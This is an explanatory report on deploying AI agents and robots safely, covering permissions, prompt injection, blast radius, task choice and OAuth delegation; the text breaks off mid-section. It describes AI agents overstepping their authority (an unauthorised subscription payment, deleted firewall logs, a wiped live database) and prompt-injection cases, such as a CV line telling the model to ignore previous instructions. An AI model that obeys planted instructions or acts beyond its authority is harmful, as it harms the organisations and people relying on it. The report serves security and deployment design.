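# Deploying AI agents and AI-controlled robots in real work: permissions, security, responsibility and the choice of first tasks

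## What changes when AI can act on systems and machines

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model chooses and takes actions through software tools to achieve a goal. Physical AI perceives the physical world and moves machines in it, as when a learned model controls a robot. A chatbot's wrong answer usually does little harm until a person acts on it, but an agent or robot may have already moved money or dropped a part before anyone checks. So besides judging whether the model is capable, the deployer, meaning the organisation that puts the agent or robot to work, must decide which systems the model may reach, which steps need a person's approval and who is responsible for the result.

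Programs have posted payments and robots have welded cars for decades, but a programmer specified in advance what those machines would do. An AI model chooses its steps as it works, using whatever tools it has, and may choose steps that no one at the deploying organization considered. This is useful because real work is full of cases nobody wrote a rule for, but it also causes many of the problems with deploying AI.

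### The agent loop

A language model on its own produces only text. The harness, the software that connects a model to its instructions, tools and execution environment, turns some of that text into action. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses the programmer Simon Willison's definition of an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The paper traces this loop through a small request to put next week's weather forecast into a spreadsheet.

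The harness first assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions, notes from earlier sessions (here, the user's location) and a description of each available tool. The model returns a tool call, which is a structured request to one program or service, in this case to fetch the forecast for the user's location and dates. The harness runs the call, adds the result to the list of messages and sends the whole list back to the model, which then calls the spreadsheet tool. This continues until the model signals that the task is complete or the harness reaches its step limit.

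Anyone may look up the weather, but a spreadsheet belongs to someone's account, so an agent needs a credential to use it. A credential is a secret, such as a password, key or token, that proves to a system who or what is making a request. The agents that Pirch and colleagues studied run in environments their users control, and they need keys for the model, log-ins for the user's accounts and access to local files. The service that receives an agent's request can check the credential but not the reasoning that led to the request.

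An agent's steps are not fixed in advance. Even a "skill", a written description of how to do a job, can lead to different tool calls depending on the model, the task and the rest of the prompt. Each result the agent fetches also becomes part of the text that influences its next step. OpenAI points out in *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for corporate security chiefs, that a harness does not by itself limit what the agent can do. The limits have to come from the machine the agent runs on and the permissions around it.

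### The robot loop

A robot run by a learned model follows a similar loop, with cameras in place of messages and motors in place of tools. The model is typically a vision-language-action model, which is first trained on web images and text and then learns to output movements. Its policy is the learned rule that determines what the robot does from what it senses. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, write this policy as $\pi(A_t \mid o_t)$. The observation $o_t$ contains the camera images, the instruction in words and the robot's own state, such as its joint positions. The output $A_t$ is a "chunk", a short run of future actions $a_t, \dots, a_{t+H-1}$.

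Computing moves in chunks of several at a time helps because the models are slow compared with the machines they drive. OpenVLA, an open model with 7 billion parameters, runs at about six steps a second on one high-end graphics card, while smooth motion requires tens of commands a second. A smaller model called π0 takes 73 milliseconds to compute a chunk and can then drive a robot at up to 50 commands a second. However, while the robot carries out a chunk, it is acting on a picture that is already out of date.

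*VoxelSBFL* (2026), a study of failure prediction in such robots, describes how ordinary controllers below the model translate its commands into motor signals by long-established methods. One of the two loops can also run inside the other. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) presents a Google reasoning model that plans a job as an agent would, and developers can give it a vision-language-action model as one of its tools.

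The robot also has a safety-rated control, a certified stop or limit that works independently of the AI model. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, divide such a control into detection, evaluation and reaction. In a typical factory cell, a light curtain detects that someone has crossed a line, a fail-safe controller evaluates the signal, and switches cut the power to the motors. Makers of the models expect deployers to add this layer. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), which describes a model that turns text, images and body position into actions, recommends collision-avoiding low-level controllers and hardware-specific safety mechanisms.

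*Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) describes how many safety-critical systems let a capable controller run only while a separate monitor certifies that conditions are safe, and otherwise switch to a simpler controller. Systems built on large AI models, including software agents, typically lack this mechanism. In many of the agents that Pirch and colleagues examined, the model, tools and file access all operate at the same level of trust, and some of the protection consists of written instructions that later text can override.

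The factory arrangement is hard to copy in an office. A light curtain can stop a fixed robot arm without any information about its task, because the arm is safe at a standstill whatever it was doing. A check on payments has no equivalent safe state, because whether a payment does harm depends on what the company wanted.

### Access and authority

OpenAI illustrates this with invoice processing. An employee compares each invoice with the purchase order and the supplier's record, and escalates anything odd. A conventional program applies fixed checks and stops when an invoice fails one. An agent interprets the invoice and related correspondence, chooses which tools to use, and can continue when information is missing.

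Suppose a subscription to a document-signing service that invoice processing depends on is about to lapse. The employee recognises the renewal as a new commitment and asks before paying. The program also stops, but only because no rule covers the case. The agent may infer that renewing the subscription supports its task, and attempt the payment. The payment may pass every check, with an approved supplier, a sum within the limit and a valid credential, even though nobody at the company has authorised a new contract.

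OpenAI's example is hypothetical, but it shows how an agent could make an unauthorised payment without any malfunction or attacker. The agent had access, meaning it was technically able to make the payment, but it lacked authority, because the organisation had not decided that this payment was part of the task. People rarely have to distinguish access from authority with conventional software, because its developers decide most of what it will do with its access when they write it.

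Computer security has good terms for describing access. One is authentication, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines as "verifying the identity of a user, process, or device". Authentication would not have helped here, because the right agent made the payment under its own credential.

Authorisation is the decision about what that actor may do, but the word covers different kinds of decision. NIST's *Glossary* for digital identity describes the decision to grant access as "typically automated by evaluating a subject's attributes". Another definition that NIST collects is a management decision, in which a senior official allows a system to operate and explicitly accepts the risk. The payment service in the example made an automated decision about the renewal without any decision by a manager.

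Least privilege is the rule that an actor gets only the access its task needs, and only for as long as the task needs it. NIST's entry on *least privilege* describes this access as "the minimum necessary to accomplish assigned tasks". For the invoice agent, this might mean a payment service that accepts only payments with a matching purchase order. The renewal has none, so the payment fails and a person finds out. The drawback is that payments also fail for legitimate invoices that arrive without a purchase order.

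A deeper difficulty is that the rule of least privilege assumes someone can list what the task needs. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST draft for industry comment, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) raise the open question of how to set least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict at launch. For the invoice case, OpenAI proposes limiting the agent's authority to the task and adding an approval step outside its control, so that routine invoices go through and new commitments wait for approval. The deployer still has to write down what counts as routine.

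### Prompt injection

An outsider can also steer an agent into exceeding its authority. In prompt injection, someone plants instructions in content an agent reads to make it act against its user's wishes. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, 2025) gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the application, and the model may comply.

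David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, attributes the weakness to how language models process text. A database can keep commands separate from data, but a language model receives everything as one stream of text and predicts what comes next, so it has no built-in boundary between the recruiter's words and the candidate's. He thinks it quite possible that no one will ever fully fix this. He compares the model to a "confused deputy", a trusted, highly privileged program that someone without those privileges can trick into acting for them. The potential harm depends on which tools the model can use. A model that only scores CVs can pass a weak candidate, while anyone who can send an invoice to an invoice agent can try to misuse its tools.

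### How far one agent can go

Since an agent's good judgement and resistance to manipulation can't be guaranteed, OpenAI suggests assessing a deployment by what the agent could do if it went wrong. The reachable surface is everything the agent can get at or affect, including records, internal systems, available actions and outside addresses. The blast radius is the harm it could still do after all enforced controls are applied. The maximum completed effect is a narrower measure, covering only the most consequential outcome the agent can bring about before a person or system independent of it must make a new decision.

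A company might use an agent to read customer cases and draft replies, with a member of staff approving each reply before it goes out. The agent has wide access because it can read sensitive records and write messages to outsiders. Approval considerably reduces the risk from the outgoing e-mail, but OpenAI notes that it does not undo the reading of a sensitive record or stop a disclosure through another permitted route.

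Suppose the same agent is also allowed to search the web to look up delivery notices. Each search query sends text to someone else's server, and no one approves the queries. An instruction planted in a customer's e-mail could lead the agent to put another customer's address into a query. The maximum completed effect is then a leak of personal data, even though a person reviews every reply. The blast radius depends on how many records the agent can open, from a few addresses to the whole customer base.

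If the deployer removes the search tool and lets the agent open only the record of the customer who wrote in, the worst the agent can do on its own is write a bad draft. Reviewing replies more carefully would not have prevented the leak.

### Undoing, copying and stopping

People can sometimes undo what software does, for example by restoring a file from a backup or reverting a change to the code. But OpenAI counts disclosed data, transferred funds and changes to live systems among the effects that may be hard or impossible to reverse. Software is also easy to copy, so a deployer can run the same agent in a thousand sessions at once. A mistake in its instructions then appears in all of them, perhaps before staff can notice.

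A robot's actions are slower than a software agent's and happen in one place, and safety standards rely on both facts. ISO (2025), the international standards body, wrote its safety requirements for industrial robots for workplaces that exclude the public and admit only working adults. According to the consultancy IBF Solutions, a companion standard requires a reduced-speed function that limits the robot to 250 millimetres a second, which gives a person some chance to step back. A crushed hand can't be restored from a backup the way data can, so safety work has to focus on preventing the movement or stopping it early. A maker can also load the same faulty control policy onto many robots, although each accident stays local.

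Cutting the power stops a fixed arm safely, but Ding and colleagues show that it makes a walking humanoid fall, which is itself a hazard. To stop safely, a humanoid has to stand still and keep its balance, which requires its own control software to keep working. In such robots, the safety layer is not yet cleanly separated from the learned policy.

### Three obstacles to deployment

Permissions are the first thing to slow a deployer down. An agent needs enough access to handle cases nobody foresaw, but any access beyond what the foreseen cases require could allow something like the subscription renewal.

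The second is security exposure, because attackers can get in through any tool or source of text the agent uses. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, describes a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to finance, e-mail and contracts. An attacker compromises one minor tool that the agent uses and gains the agent's privileges. The attacker can then alter contracts and approve payments, and the logs look legitimate because a trusted agent carried out every action.

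The third is unclear responsibility. In another of the Directorate's scenarios, several agents share a payment task, something goes wrong, and no one can tell from the scattered logs which agent or design choice caused it. OpenAI holds that whoever deployed the agent remains responsible for the outcome. That view favors OpenAI, which sells the models, and it leaves open how a deployer should divide the blame with its suppliers. Robots involve more parties, since one company may build the arm, another install it and a third employ the people who work beside it.

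## Choosing the first task: why routine work is usually picked

A deployer can avoid many of the problems with permissions, security and responsibility by giving its first agent a job in which mistakes do little harm. Deployers usually choose a routine task, meaning one that comes up often, follows a known procedure and produces a result that someone can check easily. Sorting support tickets is a good example because tickets arrive all day, the categories already exist, and a clerk who notices a wrong label can correct it in seconds.

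These features don't always occur together. Programming varies from job to job and is often difficult, yet it is one of the main uses of agents. People may choose routine work more because its mistakes are easy to catch and undo than because it is routine.

### What organisations have deployed

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, give the most detailed account of agents in real use. From April to November 2025 they interviewed 20 teams and collected 306 survey responses from people who build agents. The main results rest on the 86 responses that explicitly concerned systems in production or in a pilot.

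In the survey, 68% of deployed agents run at most 10 steps before a person intervenes, and 47% run fewer than five. Experimental prototypes run for longer, so teams seem to reduce an agent's independence once real users depend on it. The main users are the organisation's employees for 52% of the agents and outside customers for 40%. Teams told the interviewers that they start with employees because errors do less damage inside the organisation and someone is on hand to correct them.

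In 16 of the 20 interview cases, developers fixed the order of the work in advance. One agent, which helps clinicians obtain approval from insurers, always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. The model decides only how to carry out each stage. Six teams restrict their agents further by giving them read-only access. One of these agents investigates faults in live systems and proposes a repair, which an engineer carries out.

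Pan and colleagues call reliability, meaning consistently correct behaviour over time, the top challenge. In the survey, 38% of respondents ranked "core technical performance" first, against 17% for compliance and 3% for governance. But that 38% is only 11 of the 29 people who answered the question, and the category also includes speed and the ability to handle more users. The interviews are better evidence, because many teams described giving up some of what the agent could do in order to keep it predictable.

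The sample has other weaknesses. The researchers found their first interviewees through their own professional network and added others as the study went on. They advertised the survey at events for agent builders, in an online course and on social media. The interviewed teams were mostly in the Americas. Respondents could skip any question, so the figure for steps is based on 60 answers and the figure for users on 67. The study also covers only agents that reached real users, so it can't show what organisations tried and abandoned, or considered and turned down.

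Agents have spread since then, mainly in big companies. *The state of AI in 2026*, a McKinsey survey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), reports that 40% of respondents from organisations with more than \$1 billion in revenue are scaling up agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%.

There is less evidence that organisations have relaxed their control over agents. *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key* (Salivio, 2026) describes a survey of 1,100 technology workers by the programmers' forum Stack Overflow, which found that agent use had risen sharply but most organisations still limited agents' autonomy. *The State of Agentic AI in 2026*, a survey by the software vendor Nylas, found that early deployments are mostly internal and that only 4% of teams let agents act without any human approval. These surveys asked different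 people different questions, so they can't show whether the ten-step figure has changed, but they are consistent with the 2025 picture of short, supervised runs.

### How errors add up over many steps

Much of this caution is explained by how errors compound over a long job. If an agent gets each step right with probability $p$, independently of the others, it gets all $n$ steps of a job right with probability $p^n$. An agent that is right 99% of the time per step finishes a 10-step job correctly about 90% of the time, but a 100-step job only about 37% of the time. To finish the 100-step job correctly 95% of the time, it would need to get each step right about 99.95% of the time.

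Real agents can do better than this because they can check their work and recover. A coding agent can run a program, read the error message and try again. Suppose a check catches nine out of ten failed steps and the agent then gets one more attempt, with the same 99% chance of success. The chance of getting a step right rises to

$$0.99 + 0.01 \times 0.9 \times 0.99 \approx 0.9989,$$

and the agent now finishes the 100-step job about 90% of the time. A fairly ordinary check has made the long job as reliable as the short one was. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the AI evaluation nonprofit METR attributed the growing length of the tasks that models can complete mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes.

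Independence also fails in a less helpful way. An agent that misreads the request at the start may carry out every later step perfectly and still deliver the wrong thing, and if it tries again it may misread the request again. Failures then cluster in particular jobs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying would not have helped with the tasks it always failed. But a deployer who tests candidate jobs separately has a chance of finding the ones the agent handles well.

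### Why a 27-hour time horizon is not a deployment standard

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, METR, November 2026) reports time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models. That seems hard to reconcile with the practice of deployers who stop their agents after 10 steps.

A time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks. METR has skilled people complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs an agent on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. A horizon of 27 hours means the agent would complete about half of the tasks that take a skilled person 27 hours, usually in much less time.

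An agent that fails half the time is useful only if someone can easily spot and discard the failures. The horizon shrinks quickly as the required success rate goes up. The forum post *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports METR figures that put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% success, but only 25 minutes for 80%. Extending the same type of curve to 99% gives about half a minute, though this is only a rough guide to how steep the drop is. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. It expects the horizon at high reliability to grow at a similar pace to the others, so newer models should be well past half a minute.

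METR's tasks are also tidier than most office work. They are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes weaker results on tasks where success is a matter of judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The exact number of hours is also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that a systematic error in the human times could plausibly shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, although the growth rate hardly changed.

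Data from real work give shorter horizons. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents finish jobs that the company's researchers delegate, without anyone stepping in. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the October figures as 46% for jobs that would take a person two to four hours and 35% for jobs of four to eight hours. Both had risen steeply since March, from 23% and 13%, perhaps partly because researchers had learned what to delegate. These agents have a 50% chance of finishing jobs that would take a person roughly three hours, compared with up to 27 hours on METR's tasks. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) argues that the gap is even wider at 80% success, where estimates based on METR's chart are 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon. That ratio is shaky because Naam has to convert from a different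 capability index, but OpenAI's percentages don't depend on the conversion.

OpenAI's researchers still find it worth delegating jobs that agents fail more than half the time. A company wouldn't accept that failure rate from an agent that pays its suppliers, because those failures would do more harm.

### What one automated task is worth

A deployer can put these costs into a formula. The expected value of automating one task is

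$$V = B - c - e\,[(1-d)L + dr].$$

Here $B$ is the value of the labour saved and $c$ is the cost of checking the result. The agent makes an error with probability $e$, and the checks catch a share $d$ of the errors. A missed error causes a loss $L$, while a caught one costs $r$ to repair.

Suppose an agent saves \$4 of labour per task, checking costs \$0.50, the error rate is 2%, the checks catch 80% of errors, and a repair costs \$2. If the task is labelling tickets and a wrong label costs \$5, the expected cost of errors is

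$$0.02 \times (0.2 \times 5 + 0.8 \times 2) \approx \$0.05,$$

which leaves a gain of about \$3.45 per ticket. If the agent makes payments instead, and a wrong payment that nobody catches costs \$20,000, the expected cost of errors is about \$80 and the company loses \$76.53 every time it uses the agent. The agent is equally accurate in both jobs.

| Task | Loss from a missed error | Expected cost of errors | Value per task |
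|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket label | \$5 | \$0.05 | \$3.45 |
| Payment | \$20,000 | \$80.03 | −\$76.53 |
| Payment held for a day | \$50 | \$0.23 | \$3.27 |

In the last row, the company holds each payment for a day and can cancel a wrong one for \$50, even if the first check missed it. This makes the payment agent nearly as worthwhile as the ticket agent. A better model would help much less. Without the hold, halving the error rate to 1% would still leave a loss of about \$36 per payment, and the agent would break even only if its error rate fell below 0.09% or its checks caught more than 99.1% of errors. The ticket agent could be wrong half the time and still save \$2.20 per ticket.

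*READY or Not* (2026), a paper on deploying agents in companies, takes a similar approach. It assesses the agent together with the people who review its work. The deployer sets the reliability that a workflow needs, compares rules for when a person reviews a result, and picks the cheapest rule that meets the target. The deployer then tests on a separate set of cases whether the rule meets it.

The formula leaves out the cost of setting up the agent. If that comes to \$20,000, the ticket agent must handle about 5,800 tickets to recover it, so a frequent task has a clear advantage over a rare one. The formula also gives only an average, and a company that would gain from using agents over ten years may not survive an afternoon in which a thousand copies of an agent repeat the same mistake.

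A more serious problem is that the formula covers only accidental errors. An attacker who finds a hidden instruction that works on the payment agent will reuse it, and will aim for the largest payment the agent can make. Error rates from ordinary testing don't account for this, so the deployer needs a hard limit on $L$ as well as a low $e$.

### How many clean trials are enough

Before launch, the deployer has to estimate the error rate from trials. By the rule of three, if an agent completes $n$ independent trials without a failure, its true failure rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence.

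The rule follows from the probability that an agent with failure rate $q$ completes $n$ trials without failing, which is $(1-q)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% and taking logarithms gives $n \ln(1-q) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. For small $q$, $\ln(1-q) \approx -q$, so $q \approx 3/n$. An agent with a higher failure rate would complete all $n$ trials without failing less than 5% of the time.

A vendor's demonstration of 20 perfect runs is therefore compatible with a failure rate of nearly 15%, and one of 100 perfect runs with a rate of 3%. METR normally runs each task six times, so GPT-5's record on the tasks where it "always" succeeded is compatible with a failure rate of up to 39%.

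The payment agent without the one-day hold needs about 3,400 trials without a failure to bring the bound on its failure rate below 0.09%. A single failure raises the bound to about $4.7/n$ and the requirement to about 5,400 trials. Someone also has to check every trial closely enough to know whether it failed. Frequent tasks are easier to test, even if they are hard to do. A company that pays 200 invoices a day could collect 3,400 trials in 17 working days, but a company that negotiates one supply contract a month would need more than 280 years.

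The trials also have to resemble the work to come. Success on thousands of invoices from the same ten suppliers is weak evidence that an agent can handle an invoice from an eleventh. Changing the model can also make earlier trials irrelevant. Pan and colleagues found teams that kept old models running alongside new ones because a new model could break a workflow built around the old one.

### Official advice on low-risk tasks

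Government agencies recommend starting with tasks where $L$ is small. The Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies, all from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, published guidance in May 2026. They advise organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never to give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems.

The agencies see repetitive, well-defined and low-risk tasks as suitable for agents. All three conditions matter. Paying invoices, for example, is repetitive and well defined but not low-risk. The agencies also suggest that an organisation consider reducing or eliminating a low-value process, which may be safer than automating it. If nobody reads a weekly report, the company can stop producing it instead of having an agent write it.

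Practice already differed considerably from this advice before the agencies gave it. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 69% of deployed agents retrieved confidential or sensitive data, although fewer than 30 people answered that question. The advice makes sense for an organisation that can't limit what an agent can access. But taken literally, it would also rule out the insurance agent, which needs medical records to do its job.

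Security worries seem to hold deployment back, but the evidence is mostly opinion. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, asked the public for comments on agent security. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, NIST AI 800-5, May 2026) reports wide agreement among the commenters that agents bring new security threats and that these concerns are a barrier to adoption. People who answer a government request about agent security are likely to be worried about it already, and their answers don't show how many projects these worries have stopped.

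Surveys disagree about whether security is the main obstacle. In a survey by Dynatrace, which sells monitoring software, 52% of respondents named security, privacy and compliance as a barrier, more than named any other. In *State of Agent Engineering*, a survey by LangChain, which sells tools for building agents, the quality of the agents' work stood out, with 32% calling it a top barrier. The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed also put quality ahead of security. One likely reason is that those teams had already reached production, often by making their agents read-only or limiting them to internal use. The study would not have included projects that security concerns had stopped.

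### Coding agents as a counterexample

Coding agents do a lot of work that isn't routine. Tinkoff and colleagues found that about 20% of organisations, and 31% of larger enterprises, are scaling them up. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) cites a report from Stripe that the payments company merges more than 1,300 agent-written software changes each week, after human review. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that its agents could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

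These agents are still better at the simpler parts of the work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model. Longer tasks also often require human help, and more than half of the successful tasks in OpenAI's four-to-eight-hour range needed a person to step in at least once (Fortune, 2026).

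The value formula may explain why companies accept such failure rates. Suppose a coding agent saves \$200 of a programmer's time per task and review costs \$40. The agent is wrong a quarter of the time, but tests and review catch 95% of the errors. If a caught error costs \$20 to repair and a missed one costs \$500, errors cost an average of \$11 per task, and the company gains \$149. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how an agent with more than ten times the ticket agent's error rate can still be well worth using.

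Programmers can catch errors easily because they can compile the code and run tests. Pan and colleagues describe such easy checking as rare. The insurance agent's mistakes may show up only later, as financial losses or delayed approvals for patients. Only one of the 20 teams let its agent explore freely without a fixed workflow. That agent worked only in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the environment, and its output had to pass rigorous automated checks.

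Easy checking also helps developers train models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that recent acceleration in AI capabilities is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily verify an answer and developers can use the result in training. This makes it harder to say why coding agents spread early. Deployers may choose them because their output is easy to check or because the models are better at code. Programmers also build most agents and may have started with their own work.

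Programmers can also undo most of a coding agent's changes, at least until they affect a live system. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a forum post about an agent that wiped a live database in nine seconds. If a missed error in the example above cost \$200,000 instead of \$500, the gain of \$149 per task would become a loss of more than \$2,300.

Companies are more careful about letting agents change live systems. Plumb (2026), in *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes falls*, reports an August survey in which 56% of organisations with autonomous agents allowed some changes to live systems based on automated checks alone, or planned to within a year, down from 75% in July. Differences in who responded may partly explain such a large drop in one month, but even the July figure covers only certain changes and includes organisations that were still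 planning to allow them.

Passing a test doesn't guarantee that an agent worked safely. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites a benchmark in which 66% of 6,560 agent runs both completed the task and triggered a predefined warning of unsafe behaviour. The benchmark deliberately looked for such behaviour, so the rate in ordinary use may be quite different.

Agents have also spread in work that has no automatic tests, so such tests can't be the whole explanation. The Singaporean bank DBS has agents that draft corporate credit assessments for about 1,500 employees, according to *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*. No program can tell whether a credit assessment is sound, but a draft does no harm until someone relies on it. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 74% of respondents used people to evaluate their agents' output, while 42% used fixed rules. The insurance, coding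 and credit agents do very different work, but in each case someone can usually look at the result before it does any damage.

Reversibility and ease of checking therefore seem to explain adoption better than routineness does. Routine tasks still have advantages. Their frequency repays the set-up costs and provides enough trials to measure the error rate, and a known procedure gives the reviewer something to compare the result with. But frequency alone doesn't make the payment agent worth using, and companies use coding agents even though the tasks vary. The existing surveys mainly cover tasks that organisations went ahead with. A proper test would also include the tasks they rejected, and rate every task for frequency, ease of checking and reversibility.

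*The State Of Agentic AI In 2026*, by the consultancy Forrester, fits this reading. It recommends starting with "bounded tasks behind approval gates and rollback paths", which would allow quite unusual work. If a company is choosing between an agent that pays invoices and one that drafts replies to supplier disputes, the drafting agent is probably the safer place to start, as long as a person sends each reply and the agent has no other way to send anything out. The company might still pick the invoices because they are more routine.

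## Giving an agent an identity and limited permissions

Suppose a company's first agent will draft replies to supplier disputes. The agent has to read invoices, contracts and e-mails, and each system that holds them requires a credential. The company must decide whose credential the agent uses, what that credential allows and how long it lasts. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in an international report on AI safety priorities, put least privilege and traceable identity first among ten principles for managing agents. Both are old ideas in computer security, but they are harder to apply to a program that chooses its own steps.

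### Whose account the agent uses

The quickest way to set up an agent is to let it log in as the employee who uses it. The agent can then do whatever that employee can do, but no more. For a finance clerk, this might include approving payments, even if the agent only needs to draft replies. The audit trail, the record of who did what, will also show only the clerk's name. If a contract goes to the wrong supplier, an investigator can't tell whether the clerk or the agent sent it.

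A company can instead use a shared service account, which belongs to programs rather than to a person. If several agents and scripts use the same account, it ends up with every permission that any of them needs. The audit trail records the account, but not which agent used it or who set that agent to work. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that attackers can steal keys that organisations leave unchanged or share between agents. A shared key is also harder to change, because someone has to update every program that uses it.

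A service account can also let people do things their own permissions don't allow. In one of the Directorate's hypothetical cases, an agent that installs security patches can write to any file on the company's devices. An insider who isn't in the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow this and nothing checks the insider's permissions.

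The agent can also have its own identity and act on behalf of a named person. Each request then carries both identities, and the receiving system can require that both have permission. Malik, Jayasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure*, describe such a "compound identity" for agents that help to run Microsoft's cloud networks. What an agent may do is the overlap of three sets of permissions:

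$$P_{\text{effective}} = P_{\text{person}} \cap P_{\text{agent}} \cap P_{\text{context}}.$$

The context includes circumstances such as whether an incident is open. Under this rule, the patching agent couldn't delete the logs on the insider's behalf, because the insider has no permission to delete them.

The audit trail now records both the agent and the person, but this doesn't prove that the person wanted each action. A clerk who asked for a draft may not know that the agent opened a contract to write it. OpenAI therefore recommends identifying the task and the running copy of the agent as well. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue that the system should check authority as well as identity at every tool call.

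### Delegated access step by step

Delegation commonly uses OAuth, a standard that lets one program use another on someone's behalf without learning their password. The person logs in to the service that holds the data and agrees to a list of scopes, which are named permissions such as reading a calendar. The service then issues an access token, a credential that the program presents with each request. It may also issue a refresh token, which lets the program get new access tokens, sometimes for months, without asking the person again.

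OpenAI's guide adds the task to this exchange. For a supplier dispute, it could work as follows:

1. The clerk asks the agent to answer a dispute about one invoice. An identity service creates a task and issues a task token, which it binds to the clerk and to the running copy of the agent.
2. The agent needs to see the invoice, so its harness presents the task token and asks for access. If the request fits the task, the identity service returns a credential that works only for reading that invoice, and only for the next ten minutes.
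3. The harness sends this credential to the invoice system. The invoice system checks that the credential is genuine, current and intended for it, and that it covers this action on this invoice. It then returns the invoice.
4. The credential expires. When the agent finishes the draft, the task token expires as well, and the agent can't exchange it for further access.

None of these tokens has to be in the model's context. If the harness or a separate credential store holds them, a planted instruction can't make the model copy a token into an e-mail, but it could still make the agent misuse the access it has.

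### Scopes, tools and unfinished standards

Real scopes are often much broader than one invoice. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent connected to the code-hosting site GitHub. With one common type of token, the agent can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository its user can access. To summarize the open issues in one repository, it needs only two read-only tools in that repository.

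Excess permissions matter because anyone can write an issue in a public repository. Parkinson and colleagues cite a reported attack in which instructions planted in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private code and publish it. A token that could only read the public repository would have prevented this. But the user's next task might be to fix a failing build, which requires permission to change code. GitHub offers tokens that expire after an hour and cover only named repositories, so a deployer can issue a new one for each task.

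Agents often reach such services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for programs to offer tools to agents. An MCP server sends the agent a list of tools with descriptions, and the agent chooses which ones to call. For servers on the internet, MCP's authorisation rules build on OAuth. But a token that lets an agent connect to a server doesn't determine which of the server's tools a task needs. The list of tools can also change. OpenAI warns that an update may give a read-only connector the ability to write data, and recommends blocking new actions until the connector's owner has reviewed them.

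Standards for agent identity are still at an early stage. NIST has an AI Agent Standards Initiative, but in their draft, Booth and colleagues ask industry how to apply existing identity standards to agents and don't set rules. Kasselman and colleagues have submitted a draft on agent authentication and authorisation to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains OAuth. In August 2026, OpenAI described the draft as an individual submission still in progress, not an IETF standard. A company can build the four steps above from existing parts of OAuth, but it can't assume that its suppliers will represent agents and tasks in the same way.

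### What the stolen Drift tokens exposed

A theft in August 2025 shows the risk of long-lived credentials. Drift is an AI chat service for company websites, owned by the sales software company Salesloft. Many companies had connected it to Salesforce, where they kept customer records, so Drift held OAuth tokens for their Salesforce accounts. Google's Threat Intelligence Group reported that attackers stole these tokens and used them to export data from 8 to at least 18 August. Google estimated that the theft may have affected more than 700 organisations.

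The attackers didn't need a password or a second login code, because the customers had already logged in when they connected Drift. The requests reached Salesforce with valid credentials from an application that each customer had approved. The attackers also searched the exported records for passwords and cloud keys that could get them into other systems. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on 20 August.

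None of this required tricking an AI model. Short-lived access tokens would have limited the damage only if the attackers hadn't also obtained the means to renew them. Narrower scopes would have helped either way. If a company lets its chat service add new enquiries but not export existing records, someone who steals its token can't export them either.

### Redesigning the procurement agent

In the Directorate's procurement scenario, an attacker takes over a minor tool (for example, a delivery tracker) and exploits the agent's broad access. The company had reviewed the agent's permissions only at launch, and other agents had come to rely on the agent's output.

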